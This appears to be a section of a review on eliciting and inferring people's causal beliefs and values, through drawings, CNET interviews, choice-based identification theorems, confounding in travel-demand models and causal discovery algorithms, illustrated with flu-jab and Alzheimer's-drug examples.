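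A woman who says "My mother was in hospital with flu, so I have the jab" could mean that her mother's illness made her dread flu more, think it more likely, or worry about infecting her mother. Each reading needs a different graph. Ambuehl and colleagues leave open whether better coding, perhaps by computer, would solve the problem, or whether many such answers have no single graph behind them. They think people's words may be good enough to show which variables they have in mind.

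Drawing is quick and produces a whole graph, but the researcher can't be sure what the respondent meant by it. To a statistician, an arrow means only that one variable may affect another, whereas a missing arrow rules out any direct effect. A respondent who leaves an arrow out may just think the effect is unimportant. An ordinary drawing also can't show that a respondent is undecided between two graphs.

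In a 2025 experiment, Sandro Ambuehl and Jindi Huang compared two ways of asking people for their causal beliefs, as drawings and as numbers. Each participant spent 100 rounds interacting with a system of three two-valued variables. Participants then estimated how likely each variable was to take each value, both on its own and if somebody set the others. They also drew a graph of which variables affected which. The researchers report that the estimates predicted participants' choices well, while the drawings predicted neither the choices nor the estimates. A system of three abstract variables is very different from a decision about vaccination, and people may draw better graphs of subjects they know, but evidence comparing the methods is scarce.

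In *A comparison of methods to elicit causal structure*, Tatlidil, Sloman and colleagues (2025) also found that drawings did worse, though by a different standard. They showed people a labelled diagram of an object such as a desk lamp. Some drew arrows between the parts, while others answered a question about each pair, such as whether the bulb would still give light if somebody removed the outlet. A "no" counted as a causal link.

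| | True links found by questions | True links found by drawing | False links added by questions | False links added by drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of lamp | 75% | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| Ten other objects, such as a bicycle and a toilet | 54% | 29% | 23% | 9% |

The percentages for false links are out of all the false links people could have added. The questions produced more false links but still separated true links from false ones better overall.

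"True" here means true of the lamp, but a researcher modelling a person wants to know what that person believed, including any mistakes. People who work through every pair of parts may learn how the lamp works as they go, which would improve their scores but change the beliefs the researcher set out to record. Tatlidil and colleagues suggest that people don't necessarily store a fixed causal model and may construct one in response to the questions. If so, the model a person constructs in an interview will predict their choice only if they would construct a similar one when deciding.

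Their rule for turning answers into graphs also suits lamps better than decisions. It generally drops the direct arrow between two parts when an indirect path already connects them. But a flu jab can keep someone out of bed by preventing flu, and can also put her in bed for a day with a fever. The rule would remove the fever effect from her graph.

### Asking for reasons: the CNET interviews

Another method is to start from a particular decision and ask people for their reasons. Theo Arentze, Benedict Dellaert and Harry Timmermans developed the Causal Network Elicitation Technique, or CNET, to study shopping trips. *Shopping Context and Consumers' Mental Representation of Complex Shopping Trip Decision Problems* (Dellaert, Arentze and Timmermans, 2008) describes its use with 120 students in the Netherlands. The students imagined that they had just moved to a new town for an internship and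 needed to shop on a working day. They had to decide when to go, whether to combine the trip with their journey to or from work, which of three shopping centres to visit, and whether to drive, cycle or take the bus. The interviews took 55 minutes on average and went as follows.

1. The interviewer lays out a card for each decision, and the student puts the cards in the order in which she would deal with them.
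2. For each decision, the interviewer asks, "What are your considerations when faced with these alternatives?"
3. If the student names an attribute, meaning something physically observable such as opening hours, the interviewer asks why it matters. The interviewer repeats the question until the student reaches a benefit, such as saving time.
4. If she names a benefit, the interviewer asks what influences it, which leads back to attributes.
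5. When she has nothing to add about any of the decisions, she says what she would choose.

The interviewer matches each answer to a list of variables that the student can't see, adds new variables where necessary, and checks doubtful links with her. For the flu jab, a woman might say she cares where the clinic is. If the interviewer asks why, she might say that a clinic near work saves time, and the interviewer would add "saves time" to the graph as a benefit.

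The graphs changed with the situation. Students buying groceries often mentioned how many bags they would have to carry, while those buying clothes mentioned the number of shops and the atmosphere. They used fewer variables when more was at stake, averaging 15.6 for clothes they needed for a presentation the next day and 17.6 for groceries. Dellaert and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that thinking takes effort and that people can stop once one or two considerations have settled the matter. So a researcher can't expect one graph of how somebody shops to hold for every trip.

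Knowing a student's graph also made her choices significantly easier to predict. But the choices were hypothetical, and she made them right after listing her reasons to an interviewer, so some of the agreement between her graph and her choices may come from a wish to be consistent.

In *What Drives People?*, De Ceunynck, Kusumastuti and colleagues replaced the interviewer with a computer and showed people the list of variables, with definitions. The 221 participants, who lived around the Belgian city of Hasselt, planned a trip to buy a present or something to wear for a friend's party. They built their answers mostly from sets of three variables: a circumstance, a benefit it leads them to seek, and a feature of an option that provides the benefit. For example, 22% said that rain makes them seek physical comfort and so look for shelter when choosing how to travel. They could also leave out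 the circumstance, and 40% linked flexibility to freedom whatever the conditions.

Participants picked 44 different variables on average, ranging from 10 to 104. The students in the earlier interviews had mentioned about 17. The people and the tasks were different, but the visible list probably explains part of the gap. De Ceunynck and colleagues regard the list as an advantage because written cues make people less likely to forget something relevant. It may also lead people to tick things they would never think of on an actual shopping trip, since it is hard to believe that anybody weighs 104 considerations when choosing between a car and a bus.

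A CNET graph also contains two kinds of arrow. The link between shelter and comfort is a belief about the world, so it belongs in the person's subjective causal model. The link between rain and comfort means that she starts to consider comfort when it rains. This describes how she decides, so it belongs in the choice-process model, and she could be wrong about it. A researcher could check by observing whether shelter affects her choices more on wet days than on dry ones.

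The benefits are the closest thing to values in these graphs. In *A New Approach to Measure Preferences of Users in Built Environments*, Dellaert, Arentze and colleagues (2017) derive utilities for attributes directly from the graphs and illustrate the method with answers from 594 people. The model assumes people are more likely to think about a link when doing so should improve their choice, so the links they mention are evidence of what matters to them.

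The factors people leave out are harder to interpret. Few people in Hasselt considered cost when choosing how to travel. De Ceunynck and colleagues suggest that price measures might therefore have little effect, but add that people may have left cost out only because travel is currently cheap. Similarly, a woman who can have the jab free would probably not mention its price, although a large fee might well determine whether she has it.

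### Whether people's beliefs form a causal graph at all

Drawings and CNET both rely on a person having a graph to report. Screening off is one way to test whether they do. In the woman's own graph, the jab causes a sore arm and makes flu less likely, and nothing else connects the two effects. Once she knows she has had the jab, whether her arm is sore should not affect how safe from flu she feels.

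People often fail tests like this. Rehder's 2014 experiments showed this failure both in causal chains and with two effects of a common cause. People used one effect to predict the other even when they knew whether the cause was present. They also tended to treat independent causes of the same effect as correlated. The failures persisted when the variables were abstract, and time pressure does not seem to explain them.

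Park and Sloman's 2013 experiments, which Ambuehl and colleagues summarise, suggest one explanation. In one example, people reasoned about two effects of living in Africa: wearing sunglasses and wearing long sleeves. Some read that intense sunlight causes both. Others read that people wear sunglasses because of the sun but long sleeves to protect against malaria. Across several such examples, people estimated how likely one effect was when the cause was present, then estimated it again after learning that the other effect was absent.

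| | Knowing only that the cause is present | Also knowing that the other effect is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Both effects arise in the same way | 75.8% | 66.5% |
| The effects arise in different ways | 75.1% | 72.0% |

If screening off held, the estimates would not fall at all. The larger fall makes sense if people have an extra variable in mind. For example, somebody who isn't wearing long sleeves may live where the sun is weaker and so may not need sunglasses either. The woman who takes soreness as a sign that the vaccine is working reasons in the same way.

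```
What the observer drew

jab ----> sore arm
jab ----> flu

What she believes

jab ----> immune response ----> sore arm
          immune response ----> flu
```

She makes no mistake according to her own graph, where a missing reaction is evidence of a weak immune response and so of a higher risk of flu. The observer can repair the model by adding the variable.

This explanation is incomplete, since estimates also fell slightly when the effects arose in different ways, and abstract variables give people little background knowledge to draw on. People may suspect that the variables are imperfectly measured, which a graph could also represent. They may instead expect connected things to occur together, or judge from a small, biased sample of possible cases that they imagine. In either of the last two cases, the observer would need a model of how people reason as well as their graph. Ambuehl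 and colleagues know of no explanation widely accepted as fitting all the results.

People do better in simpler settings. In a 2024 experiment by Ambuehl and Thysen, participants chose which of two graphs fitted some data. About two thirds consistently chose correctly when the choice depended on recognizing that fixing the middle variable in a chain blocks the influence of the first cause. But the variables were abstract, the data were plentiful and the graphs were already drawn.

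In a 2025 experiment, Ambuehl and Huang tested whole sets of beliefs. For each possible graph, they worked out what a participant would believe if she fitted it to the data. They then looked for the weighted average of these sets that came closest to her answers. Such a mixture could describe someone who is unsure which graph is right. Suppose the woman gives even odds to a graph in which the jab cuts her risk by 0.4 and one in which it does nothing. On average she expects a cut of 0.2, so she has the jab with a probability of 73%, as she would if she were certain of that cut. If a doctor then convinces her that one of the graphs is correct, the probability will rise to 95% if it is the first or fall to 27% if it is the second.

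Even a mixture of 25 graphs can fit only a fairly limited range of beliefs, because the graphs' predictions overlap. Ambuehl and colleagues report that participants' beliefs were about three times closer to the best mixture than random beliefs were, although much of the variation remained unexplained. Random beliefs are also an easy standard to beat, since a participant who had only noticed which outcomes were common might well beat it without having any graph in mind.

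Ambuehl and Huang (2026), in *Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions*, registered a follow-up with 1,080 participants and 80 rounds per task. Their analysis plan sets tougher standards, including whether a mixture fits participants' own beliefs better than beliefs randomly reassigned between them, and how much people's answers differ when they face the same question twice. But even a perfect fit would not show which graphs a person has in mind, because different mixtures can imply the same beliefs.

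### Finding the variables in raw data

In all these methods, a researcher has to write down or approve the variables. In *causal representation learning*, a computer instead starts with raw data, such as images or text, and tries to recover both the variables that produced the data and the arrows between them. PabloAMC's second proposal for learning human preferences used this approach.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain when a program can recover hidden variables from data, with the aim of understanding what goes on inside language models. The usual assumption is that hidden variables c produce the observations x through an unknown function g, so that x = g(c), and the program has to reverse g. Even a successful program normally recovers the variables but not their order or scale. It might rank women by how much they dislike flu, for example, but not measure how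 that compares with their dislike of a sore arm. Without further assumptions or other kinds of data, the variables are not identifiable at all.

Two variables are enough to show why. Let a be a woman's dislike of flu and b her inconvenience, both measured from the average. Suppose that across women they are independent and follow the same bell curve (the normal distribution). Now define two new variables:

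u = (a + b) / √2

v = (a − b) / √2

The variables u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Since a = (u + v) / √2 and b = (u − v) / √2, any data that could come from a and b could equally come from u and v. A program with only the data can't determine which pair is real. If it chooses u and v, her dislike of flu will be spread equally over two nodes, and an intervention on either node will change both her dislike and her inconvenience.

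Data from interventions can settle which pair of variables to use. Suppose the program also has data from after a clinic moved closer to some of the women, which changed b but not a. That same move changed both u and v. A program that picks the description in which the fewest variables changed will therefore choose a and b.

Joshi and colleagues say that identification typically requires data from several interventions on the hidden variables. They give the example of *sparse shift autoencoders*, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. Under its assumptions, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary. But if the sentiment of the texts always changes along with their topic, it can't separate the two. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same and that nobody can tell apart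 without a magnet.

Moving a clinic changes inconvenience, but no known intervention changes only a woman's dislike of flu. If every event in the data that raises her dislike also raises her estimate of the risk, as the friend's stay in hospital might, the program may learn a single variable for alarm about flu, which combines a value with a belief. If a doctor later corrected her belief, the program would record the correction as a change in what she wants.

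Preferences may also belong in several nodes. The woman may dislike flu because of the week in bed, the lost pay and the danger to her mother, and each of these could change without the others. A single node for dislike would then be too coarse, as "inconvenience" was. So a program that spreads her preferences over several nodes may have mixed up the real variables or found them. To tell which, researchers could look for changes that ought to affect only one of the nodes. If her employer introduced full sick pay, for example, the node for lost pay should change and the other two should not.

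## Recovering a person's causal beliefs from their choices

An observer may be able to infer a person's causal graph from her choices, even if she can't reliably draw or describe it. The observer shows her a set of data, sees what she chooses, then changes the data and sees whether her choice changes. Two people who see the same data and want the same thing will sometimes choose differently because they disagree about which correlations are causal.

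### A doctor and an Alzheimer's drug

In *Subjective Causality in Choice*, the economists Andrew Ellis and Heidi Christina Thysen give the example of a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Plaques (protein deposits outside the brain's nerve cells) and tangles (clumps of a different protein inside them) accompany the disease. Patients who take the drug almost never have plaques, and patients who don't take it almost always do. The doctor cares only about her patients' health, and she has records of 80 simulated patients.

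| | Healthy | Diseased | Share healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plaque, no tangles | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Plaque, no tangles | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| No plaque, tangles | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Plaque, tangles | 9 | 21 | 30% |

Of the 40 patients without plaque, 20 are healthy (50%), compared with 16 of the 40 with plaque (40%), so clearing plaque looks helpful. But among patients with tangles, those who also have plaque are healthy more often, and the same is true among patients without tangles. The comparison reverses because patients with tangles are much less likely to be healthy, and three quarters of the patients with plaque have tangles, compared with one quarter of those without plaque.

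Whether the doctor should adjust for tangles depends on where she thinks they come from.

```
Tangles as a result of treatment

drug ----> plaque ----> health
drug ----> tangles ----> health
           tangles ----> plaque

Tangles as a confounder

tangles ----> drug ----> plaque ----> health
tangles ----> plaque
tangles ----> health
```

A doctor who holds the first graph thinks the drug prevents tangles, so she counts the lower rate of tangles among treated patients as one of its benefits. She predicts that 50% of patients will be healthy with the drug and 40% without it, so she prescribes it.

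A doctor who holds the second graph thinks that the tangles came first and influenced who received the drug. She adjusts for them, as the observer in the flu-jab example adjusted for the on-site clinic. Half of all the patients have tangles, so she gives the two groups equal weight:

with the drug: ½ × 60% + ½ × 20% = 40%

without the drug: ½ × 70% + ½ × 30% = 50%

She doesn't prescribe it. A drug company that knows the doctor holds one of these two graphs can tell which from her decision.

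The records can't show which doctor is right, because the two graphs are Markov equivalent. They differ only in the direction of the arrow between drug and tangles. The doctors may disagree about whether the clinic measured tangles before or after treatment.

A single decision is also consistent with other graphs. A doctor who thinks the drug works only through plaque, and who ignores tangles, would also predict 50% and 40% and prescribe the drug. To tell her apart from the doctor who thinks the drug prevents tangles, the company could show both doctors records in which treated patients have fewer tangles than untreated patients but just as much plaque. Only the doctor who thinks the drug prevents tangles would then see a reason to prescribe it.

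### The formal set-up

In Ellis and Thysen's model, the *dataset* q records how often each action occurred together with each combination of variable values. The *choice rule* ρ(a, q) is the share of occasions on which the doctor takes action a after seeing dataset q. The *outcome* is the one variable she cares about, here health. Her causal graph is R.

To predict what action a will do, she takes each variable in turn and looks up how often it has a given value when its direct causes, according to R, have theirs. She multiplies these frequencies together:

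q_R(x | do(a)) = q(x₁ | causes of x₁) × … × q(xₙ | causes of xₙ)

From this she works out the probability of each outcome under each action, and then each action's expected utility. The observer assumes only that she most often takes the action with the highest expected utility. A doctor who follows the logit rule meets this condition, and so does one who always takes the best option.

The product has no term for the action because the theory assumes the doctor regards her own choice as an intervention. If a doctor with the confounder graph regarded it as an observation instead, she would notice that treated patients are healthy more often than untreated ones (50% versus 40%) and prescribe the drug. The company would wrongly conclude that she held the other graph.

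Some experimental evidence supports the assumption. In *Decision Makers Conceive of Their Choices as Interventions* (2009), the psychologists York Hagmayer and Steven Sloman argued from experiments that people use causal models to decide and think of a choice as acting on the model from outside. Ambuehl and colleagues also list as an established finding that people draw different inferences from watching a variable than from setting it. In *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making* (2019), Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante repeat Pearl's example that people who didn't make this distinction might stop going to the doctor to avoid being diagnosed as sick.

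### What the choices reveal

Ellis and Thysen's main theorem is that two graphs lead to the same choices in every dataset exactly when they have the same outcome, the same confounders, and the same shortest chains of arrows from the action or a confounder to the outcome. A confounder here is a variable that the doctor believes both influenced which action people took in the data and shares an effect with that action. A chain is shortest if no arrow skips any of its steps. In the first graph above, drug → tangles → plaque → health is not a shortest chain, because the arrow from tangles to health skips plaque.

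The observer finds these features by breaking correlations in the data and checking whether the doctor still prefers one action.

1. Find out what every chain passes through. The observer makes plaque independent of everything else, while treated patients still have fewer tangles and better health. If the doctor is now equally likely to prescribe or not, every chain she believes in passes through plaque.
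2. Put the variables in order. Suppose her only chain is drug → plaque → tangles → health. If the observer makes tangles independent of health, she becomes indifferent, which shows that the two are neighbours in the chain. If the observer instead makes plaque independent of health, she may still have a preference, so those two are not neighbours.
3. Look for confounders. The observer picks a variable that is on none of the chains from the drug and makes the treatment independent of everything except that variable. If the doctor still has a preference, she must be adjusting for it.

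The observer doesn't need to know in advance what the doctor cares about, because the outcome is the last variable in every chain. If the doctor follows the logit rule, the observer can also infer her utilities from her choices, apart from an arbitrary constant. The method can therefore recover some of a person's values as well as their beliefs.

Some parts of her graph stay hidden.

| What stays hidden | Why |
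|---|---|
| Whether plaque also affects health by way of tangles, when there is already an arrow from plaque to health | The predicted total effect of plaque is the same |
| The direction of the arrow between plaque and tangles, when the drug affects both directly and both affect health | The shortest chains are the same |
| Anything she thinks poor health causes, such as moving to a care home | It has no bearing on her prediction of health |

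These gaps can matter when new actions become available. Suppose a company develops a drug that clears tangles but not plaque. A doctor who believes that plaque harms health partly by causing tangles will expect the new drug to help, while one who thinks tangles are irrelevant will not, even though both would have made the same choices about the first drug in every dataset.

The theorem also depends on strong assumptions, including that whenever two variables both cause a third, an arrow joins the two causes. This excludes some ordinary beliefs, such as a woman's belief that the flu jab and an outbreak at work both affect her risk of flu but are unrelated to each other. Ellis and Thysen defend the restriction because it ensures that the doctor gets the overall frequency of each variable right even if her graph is wrong, and because psychological experiments suggest that people prefer explanations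 with few unexplained causes. They say that observers could identify the excluded graphs by similar but more tedious methods.

The doctor must also read every frequency correctly and combine them without error. Rehder's experiments on causal chains suggest that people often don't. If the doctor believes that the drug works only through plaque, but still treats the drug as informative about health once she knows about plaque, she may favour it even when plaque is unrelated to health. The observer would then wrongly add an arrow from drug to health.

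She must also keep the same graph whatever the data show, and care about only one outcome. The theorem extends to several outcomes if they all have direct causal links to one another, but Ellis and Thysen leave other cases open. The woman in the flu-jab example cares about both flu and a sore arm, and neither causes the other in her graph, so the theorem does not cover her.

Even when the method works, a recovered graph may reflect what someone has had the chance to learn. Suppose a doctor has seen one study of the drug's effect on plaque and another linking plaque to disease, but no data on all three variables together. If she assumes there are no other connections, she will act exactly like someone who believes that the drug works only through plaque. Ellis and Thysen mention a real case with this structure, in which American regulators approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it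 reduced plaque, although there was limited evidence that it affected the disease.

### When choices produce the data

So far the observer has supplied the data, but people also learn from the results of their own choices. Ellis and Thysen model this by building the dataset from how often the doctor uses each treatment and what happens to her patients. She bases her choices on predictions from data that her own choices produced. They look for steady states, in which these data lead her to keep choosing treatments in the same proportions.

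In one example, a doctor believes that treatments affect health only through plaque. She can use an old treatment or a new one, with these results:

| | Plaque, healthy | Plaque, sick | No plaque, healthy | No plaque, sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New treatment | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Old treatment | 0% | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

If she nearly always uses the old treatment, nearly all her patients with plaque are sick. The new treatment always produces plaque, so she expects it to fail. If she nearly always uses the new treatment, nearly all her patients with plaque are healthy, and she expects the old treatment to do worse. With health worth 30 units of utility, there are three steady states, in which she uses the old treatment more than 99% of the time, about a third of the time, or less than 3% of the time.

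A doctor who starts with the old treatment may never find out that the new one would make every patient healthy. Ellis and Thysen compare this to *status quo bias*, a tendency to stick with earlier decisions, and to *congruence bias*, a failure to test alternatives to what one already believes.

In another example, three treatments each leave half the patients healthy. Under treatment A, every patient has plaque. Under B, only the healthy patients have plaque, and under C, only the sick ones do. The doctor again believes that treatments work only through plaque, and health is worth 6 units to her.

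When only A and B are available, every healthy patient has plaque, so she concludes that plaque is good for people and prefers A, which always produces it. In the steady state she uses A 84% of the time and B 16%. An observer who inverted the logit rule without knowing her beliefs would conclude that she values A 1.6 units more than B. But she cares only about health, and the two treatments are equally good for it.

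Adding C removes the correlation between plaque and health, and she then uses each treatment a third of the time, which doubles B's share. This can't happen in standard random utility models, where a new option never increases an old option's share. An observer who fits such a model to her choices will get her values wrong, however much data there is.

The same feedback could sustain a biased hiring practice. Suppose a firm thinks that education alone affects productivity, when education predicts productivity only among majority workers. The more majority workers the firm hires, the more valuable education will appear.

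The theory still makes testable predictions. If the doctor thinks treatments work only through plaque, she will use two treatments equally often whenever they produce plaque equally often, whatever else they do. If adding a treatment doesn't change how strongly plaque seems to affect health, the ratios between how often she chooses the other treatments will stay the same. When her graph is correct for the treatments available, her choices will follow the ordinary logit rule.

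### Deriving the model from preferences between interventions

The best-known *representation theorem*, by the statistician Leonard Savage, derives probabilities and utilities from preferences that satisfy certain axioms. Halpern and Piermont's *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making* derives structural equations as well. To apply their theorem, an observer must know how a person ranks interventions, including conditional ones such as "if the economy is growing fast, raise the interest rate; otherwise lower it". The observer doesn't need data on what the person has seen.

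In their example, the US Federal Reserve believes that a high interest rate keeps inflation low but reduces employment unless the economy is growing fast. High employment adds 2 units of value for the Fed, and high inflation subtracts 1. If growth is fast, a high rate gives 2 units and a low rate gives 1. If growth is slow, a high rate gives 0 and a low rate gives 1. The Fed therefore prefers a high rate to a low one if it thinks fast growth is more likely than not, but it would most prefer to set the rate according to growth.

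The theorem uses indifference to recover equations from preferences. Suppose that, when growth is slow, the Fed is indifferent between raising the rate and raising the rate while also forcing employment to be low. This suggests the Fed believes that raising the rate would make employment low anyway.

The axioms require the following:

- **Cancellation.** Her preferences depend only on which interventions a plan carries out in which circumstances, and they are consistent. In particular, she can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.
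- **Model uniqueness.** She may be unsure about outside circumstances, such as growth, but not about the equations.
- **Definiteness.** She acts as if each intervention would lead to some definite value of every other variable.
- **Centeredness.** Setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else.
- **Recursivity.** Causes never run in a loop.

More than one causal model may fit preferences that satisfy these axioms. The model is unique if exactly one value passes each indifference test in the circumstances the person considers possible. If more than one value passes, the person's choices may not reveal their beliefs. For example, if the woman deciding about the jab minds three days in bed exactly as much as four, her choices can't show which of the two she expects.

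Even when a person's choices identify a unique set of equations, they don't identify probabilities and utilities separately. In Halpern and Piermont's general theorem, utility can depend on outside circumstances, so only the product of probability and utility affects the ranking. For example, the Fed might think fast growth is twice as likely as slow growth. It would rank every plan the same way if it thought the two equally likely but gave outcomes under fast growth twice as much utility. To tell these cases apart, an observer needs a further assumption, such as that the Fed cares only about inflation and employment.

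Schenone's *Causality* (2017) uses bets instead. The decision maker first fixes the values of some variables, then bets money on the others. In the main example, an econometrician called Alex can bet $1 at even odds that a Mr Kane earns more than $100,000 a year. Alex might take the bet after learning that Kane has a degree, but refuse it after forcing Kane to get one, because a degree Kane chose to get is also evidence of his ability. Schenone takes Alex to believe that education causes earnings if Alex's preferences among bets on earnings change when Alex intervenes to change education and hold everything else fixed.

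Schenone's axioms rule out loops and require each direct cause to carry information about its effect that the other causes lack. Two variables with no arrow between them must also carry no information about each other once Alex knows the direct causes of both. If Alex also maximises expected utility, thinks every combination of values is possible and includes every confounder in the model, exactly one graph fits the bets. With one more axiom, Alex can calculate the effects of interventions from beliefs about observed data, as in Pearl's framework. Under this axiom, once Alex knows the values of all a variable's direct causes, it makes no difference to Alex's beliefs about the variable whether somebody set those values or they arose by themselves.

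| | What the observer varies | What the choices reveal | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis and Thysen | The data the person sees | Confounders, shortest chains to the outcome, and utilities | Arrows that don't affect predictions of the outcome |
| Halpern and Piermont | The interventions on offer | Equations, with probabilities and utilities that fit | Differences between results she values equally |
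| Schenone | The interventions, and bets on what follows | The whole graph | No arrows, if the axioms hold |

Schenone's method reveals more of a person's causal beliefs than the other two methods because the observer can offer her a money bet on any variable, which gives her a reason to care about it. The others reveal those beliefs only where they affect something she already cares about.

All three assume that the person is certain of her causal model. Halpern and Piermont suggest representing doubt with an extra variable that acts as a switch, so that the interest rate affects inflation only if the switch is on. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues instead prove a version of Savage's theorem in which a rational person gives each possible causal model a probability and chooses by averaging over them.

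### Using the methods on real people

The biggest practical obstacle is the number of choices the observer needs. Ellis and Thysen prove that a finite number of specially constructed datasets is enough, at least for graphs without confounders. The simplest way to find out which groups of variables every chain passes through is to use one dataset for each group. Three variables besides the action make 7 groups, and ten make 1,023. For each dataset, the observer needs about 400 choices to estimate how often the person takes each action to within 5 percentage points. That comes to about 2,800 choices for three variables and 400,000 for ten. A cleverer search could skip many of the groups, but the observer would still need more datasets to put the variables in order.

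Halpern and Piermont's theorem starts from an even larger set of preferences. Their Federal Reserve example has only five variables, each with two values, but these allow about 6 × 10⁴⁵ conditional plans, and the theorem assumes that the Fed can rank them all. Some of the plans are impossible to carry out, since no central bank can set employment directly, so an observer would have to ask about imaginary choices. Schenone acknowledges that similar imaginary interventions may be hard to test in a laboratory, but says this doesn't matter because the axioms are rules for how a statistical model should make inferences, whether or not people follow them.

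A more modest use looks feasible. Ellis and Thysen suggest that their results could help researchers design survey questions and check whether people actually use the causal model they describe. If an interview leaves only two candidate graphs, one well-chosen dataset may be enough to decide between them, as in the doctor example.

Real people may also violate the axioms of rational choice. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues cite a critique by Daniel Ellsberg, whose best-known example involves bets on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns. The first urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and the second holds an unknown mixture of the two. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whether the winning colour is red or black, and no single set of probabilities for the second urn can justify both preferences.

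This kind of caution could mislead an observer about the doctor's graph. If she declines the drug because she distrusts the evidence on new treatments, the company may conclude that she sees tangles as a confounder. Other departures from expected utility matter less in this example. Health has only two possible outcomes, so it is enough that she usually picks the treatment with the higher predicted chance of health. With more outcomes, the exact form of her preferences would matter, and it would be harder to tell a false belief from an unusual value.

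In April 2026, Ambuehl and colleagues wrote that economic applications of mistaken causal models were largely theoretical because empirical research in economics was only beginning. They added that cognitive scientists have mostly studied how people learn the true causal structure, and less often how people act when they get it wrong.

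## Measuring which factors cause a choice

Even an observer who knew a woman's causal beliefs exactly would not know how much they affect what she does. Her choice about vaccination depends on her belief about the vaccine, the trip to the clinic, her colleagues' opinions and the weather. The choice-process model includes the sizes of these effects, and the easiest evidence to obtain about them is a record of people's past choices.

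### When people choose their own circumstances

Travel researchers often fit logit models to household surveys, then use the fitted weights to forecast what a bus lane or a parking charge would do. In *Causal Inference in Travel Demand Modeling (and the lack thereof)*, Brathwaite and Walker (2017) argue that this confuses observing a behaviour with causing it. For example, people who choose to cycle to work at least three times a week probably also ride a lot for fun. People made to cycle to work that often in a trial would probably ride less for fun, because some of them dislike cycling.

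Brathwaite describes enjoying cycling to work and therefore looking only for homes within three miles of the workplace. In a model fitted to survey data, the short journey would appear to cause the cycling, although the wish to cycle is partly why the journey was short.

The same thing can happen with flu jabs. Suppose half the women in a town dislike flu by 10 units and half don't mind it, and all of them expect the jab to cut their risk by 0.2. One doctor's surgery gives jabs on site, so inconvenience is 1 for its patients and 3 for everyone else. If 80% of the women who dislike flu register there, but only 20% of the others do, 64% of the surgery's patients will have the jab, compared with 9% of other women. A researcher who can't see how much each woman dislikes flu, and who inverts the logit rule, will conclude that the extra inconvenience lowers utility by 2.9 units, when it actually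 lowers it by 2.

Brathwaite and Walker argue that for a model to remain valid when conditions change drastically, the researcher needs both the right assumptions about behaviour and an account of why people faced the travel times and costs that they did. A traditional view in their field is that the assumptions are enough. McFadden's forecast for the BART trains came close without a full account of the times and costs, but one good forecast can't show that weights estimated this way are generally safe to use.

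The problem is harder when researchers forecast how people will respond to a new policy. San Francisco wanted to know how people would travel to a planned development on Treasure Island, where nobody had yet lived under any of the proposed policies. In such cases, researchers describe each policy as a set of features, such as time and cost, and add up the features' effects. They therefore need to know the causal effect of every feature, and each feature may have its own confounders.

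Measuring more variables helps if they include the confounders, but Brathwaite and Walker warn that adding the wrong variable can make an estimate worse. Another remedy is to use an *instrument*, something that changes the factor of interest and affects the choice only through that factor. The American draft lottery served as an instrument for military service. If the town's surgeries had filled their lists by lottery, that lottery would be an instrument for inconvenience. Economists agree that good instruments are hard to find.

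### Pooling people who decide differently

Even assigning women to surgeries at random wouldn't give the right answer for each woman in the town. Of those with an on-site clinic, 50% would have the jab, compared with 16% of those without. The logit rule converts this gap to 1.7 units, but the extra inconvenience actually lowers the jab's value by 2 units for every woman. The estimate is too low because the women differ in how much they dislike flu, and the average of two logit curves is flatter than either.

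The distortion can be larger when people have different graphs. Take a workplace where half the staff decide as the woman in the original example does, so 73% of them have the jab if they believe in it and 27% if they don't. Of the other half, 73% have it whatever they believe, because a nurse comes to their desks. If belief is independent of which half someone is in, a pooled survey will find that 73% of believers and 50% of disbelievers have the jab. Inverting the logit rule gives 0.2 × D = 1, so dislike of flu appears to be 5. It is actually 10 for the first half, and the second half's choices contain no information about it.

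Researchers can split the data if they know which people are likely to differ. *Causation versus Prediction* (Chauhan, Sutradhar and colleagues, 2023) divided a Chicago travel survey by area and built separate graphs for the North, West and South sides, which have very different incomes and transport. All three graphs showed trip distance and whether the household had a vehicle as direct causes of how people travelled. Agreement across such different areas gives the result some support, but people within one area can also decide differently, and no survey records all of these differences.

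### What causal discovery algorithms recover

Chauhan and colleagues produced the Chicago graphs with a *causal discovery algorithm*, which takes a table of data and returns a graph, or a set of graphs that fit the data equally well. They used the PC algorithm, one of the most popular. With plentiful data on all five variables in the flu-jab graph, it would work as follows.

1. Join every pair of variables with a line, which makes ten lines.
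2. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent. Dislike of flu and inconvenience are independent of each other, of information and of belief, so five lines disappear.
3. Remove the line between any two variables that become independent when other variables are held fixed. Belief screens off information from choice, so that line goes and four remain.
4. Find pairs of unjoined variables with a shared neighbour. If they were independent without holding that neighbour fixed, point both arrows into it. This gives the arrows from belief, dislike and inconvenience to choice.
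5. Add any directions that follow from the arrows already drawn. None do here, so the line between information and belief keeps no arrowhead.

The result is correct, but the algorithm assumes that the data include every common cause of any two variables, and real data on vaccination would not include dislike of flu. In the earlier example, leaflets have no effect but appeal more to women who dislike flu. If the data cover only leaflets, inconvenience and choice, the algorithm will find that leaflets and inconvenience are independent and that both correlate with choice. In step 4 it will then wrongly draw an arrow from leaflets to choice, however many women are in the data.

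A related algorithm, Fast Causal Inference (FCI), allows for hidden common causes. In this case it would output the weaker but true conclusion that either the leaflets affect the choice or a hidden factor affects both.

Chauhan, Riis and colleagues (2022), in *Determining Causality in Travel Mode Choice*, compared four algorithms on 21,618 trips in the New York area, made by car, by public transport or on foot. They gave each algorithm obvious facts, for example that how somebody travels can't affect their age. The resulting graphs had 16, 31, 36 and 91 arrows. In all four graphs, distance and the number of vehicles a household owned were direct causes of taking public transport and of walking. No factor was a direct cause of choosing the car in all four, not even the number of vehicles.

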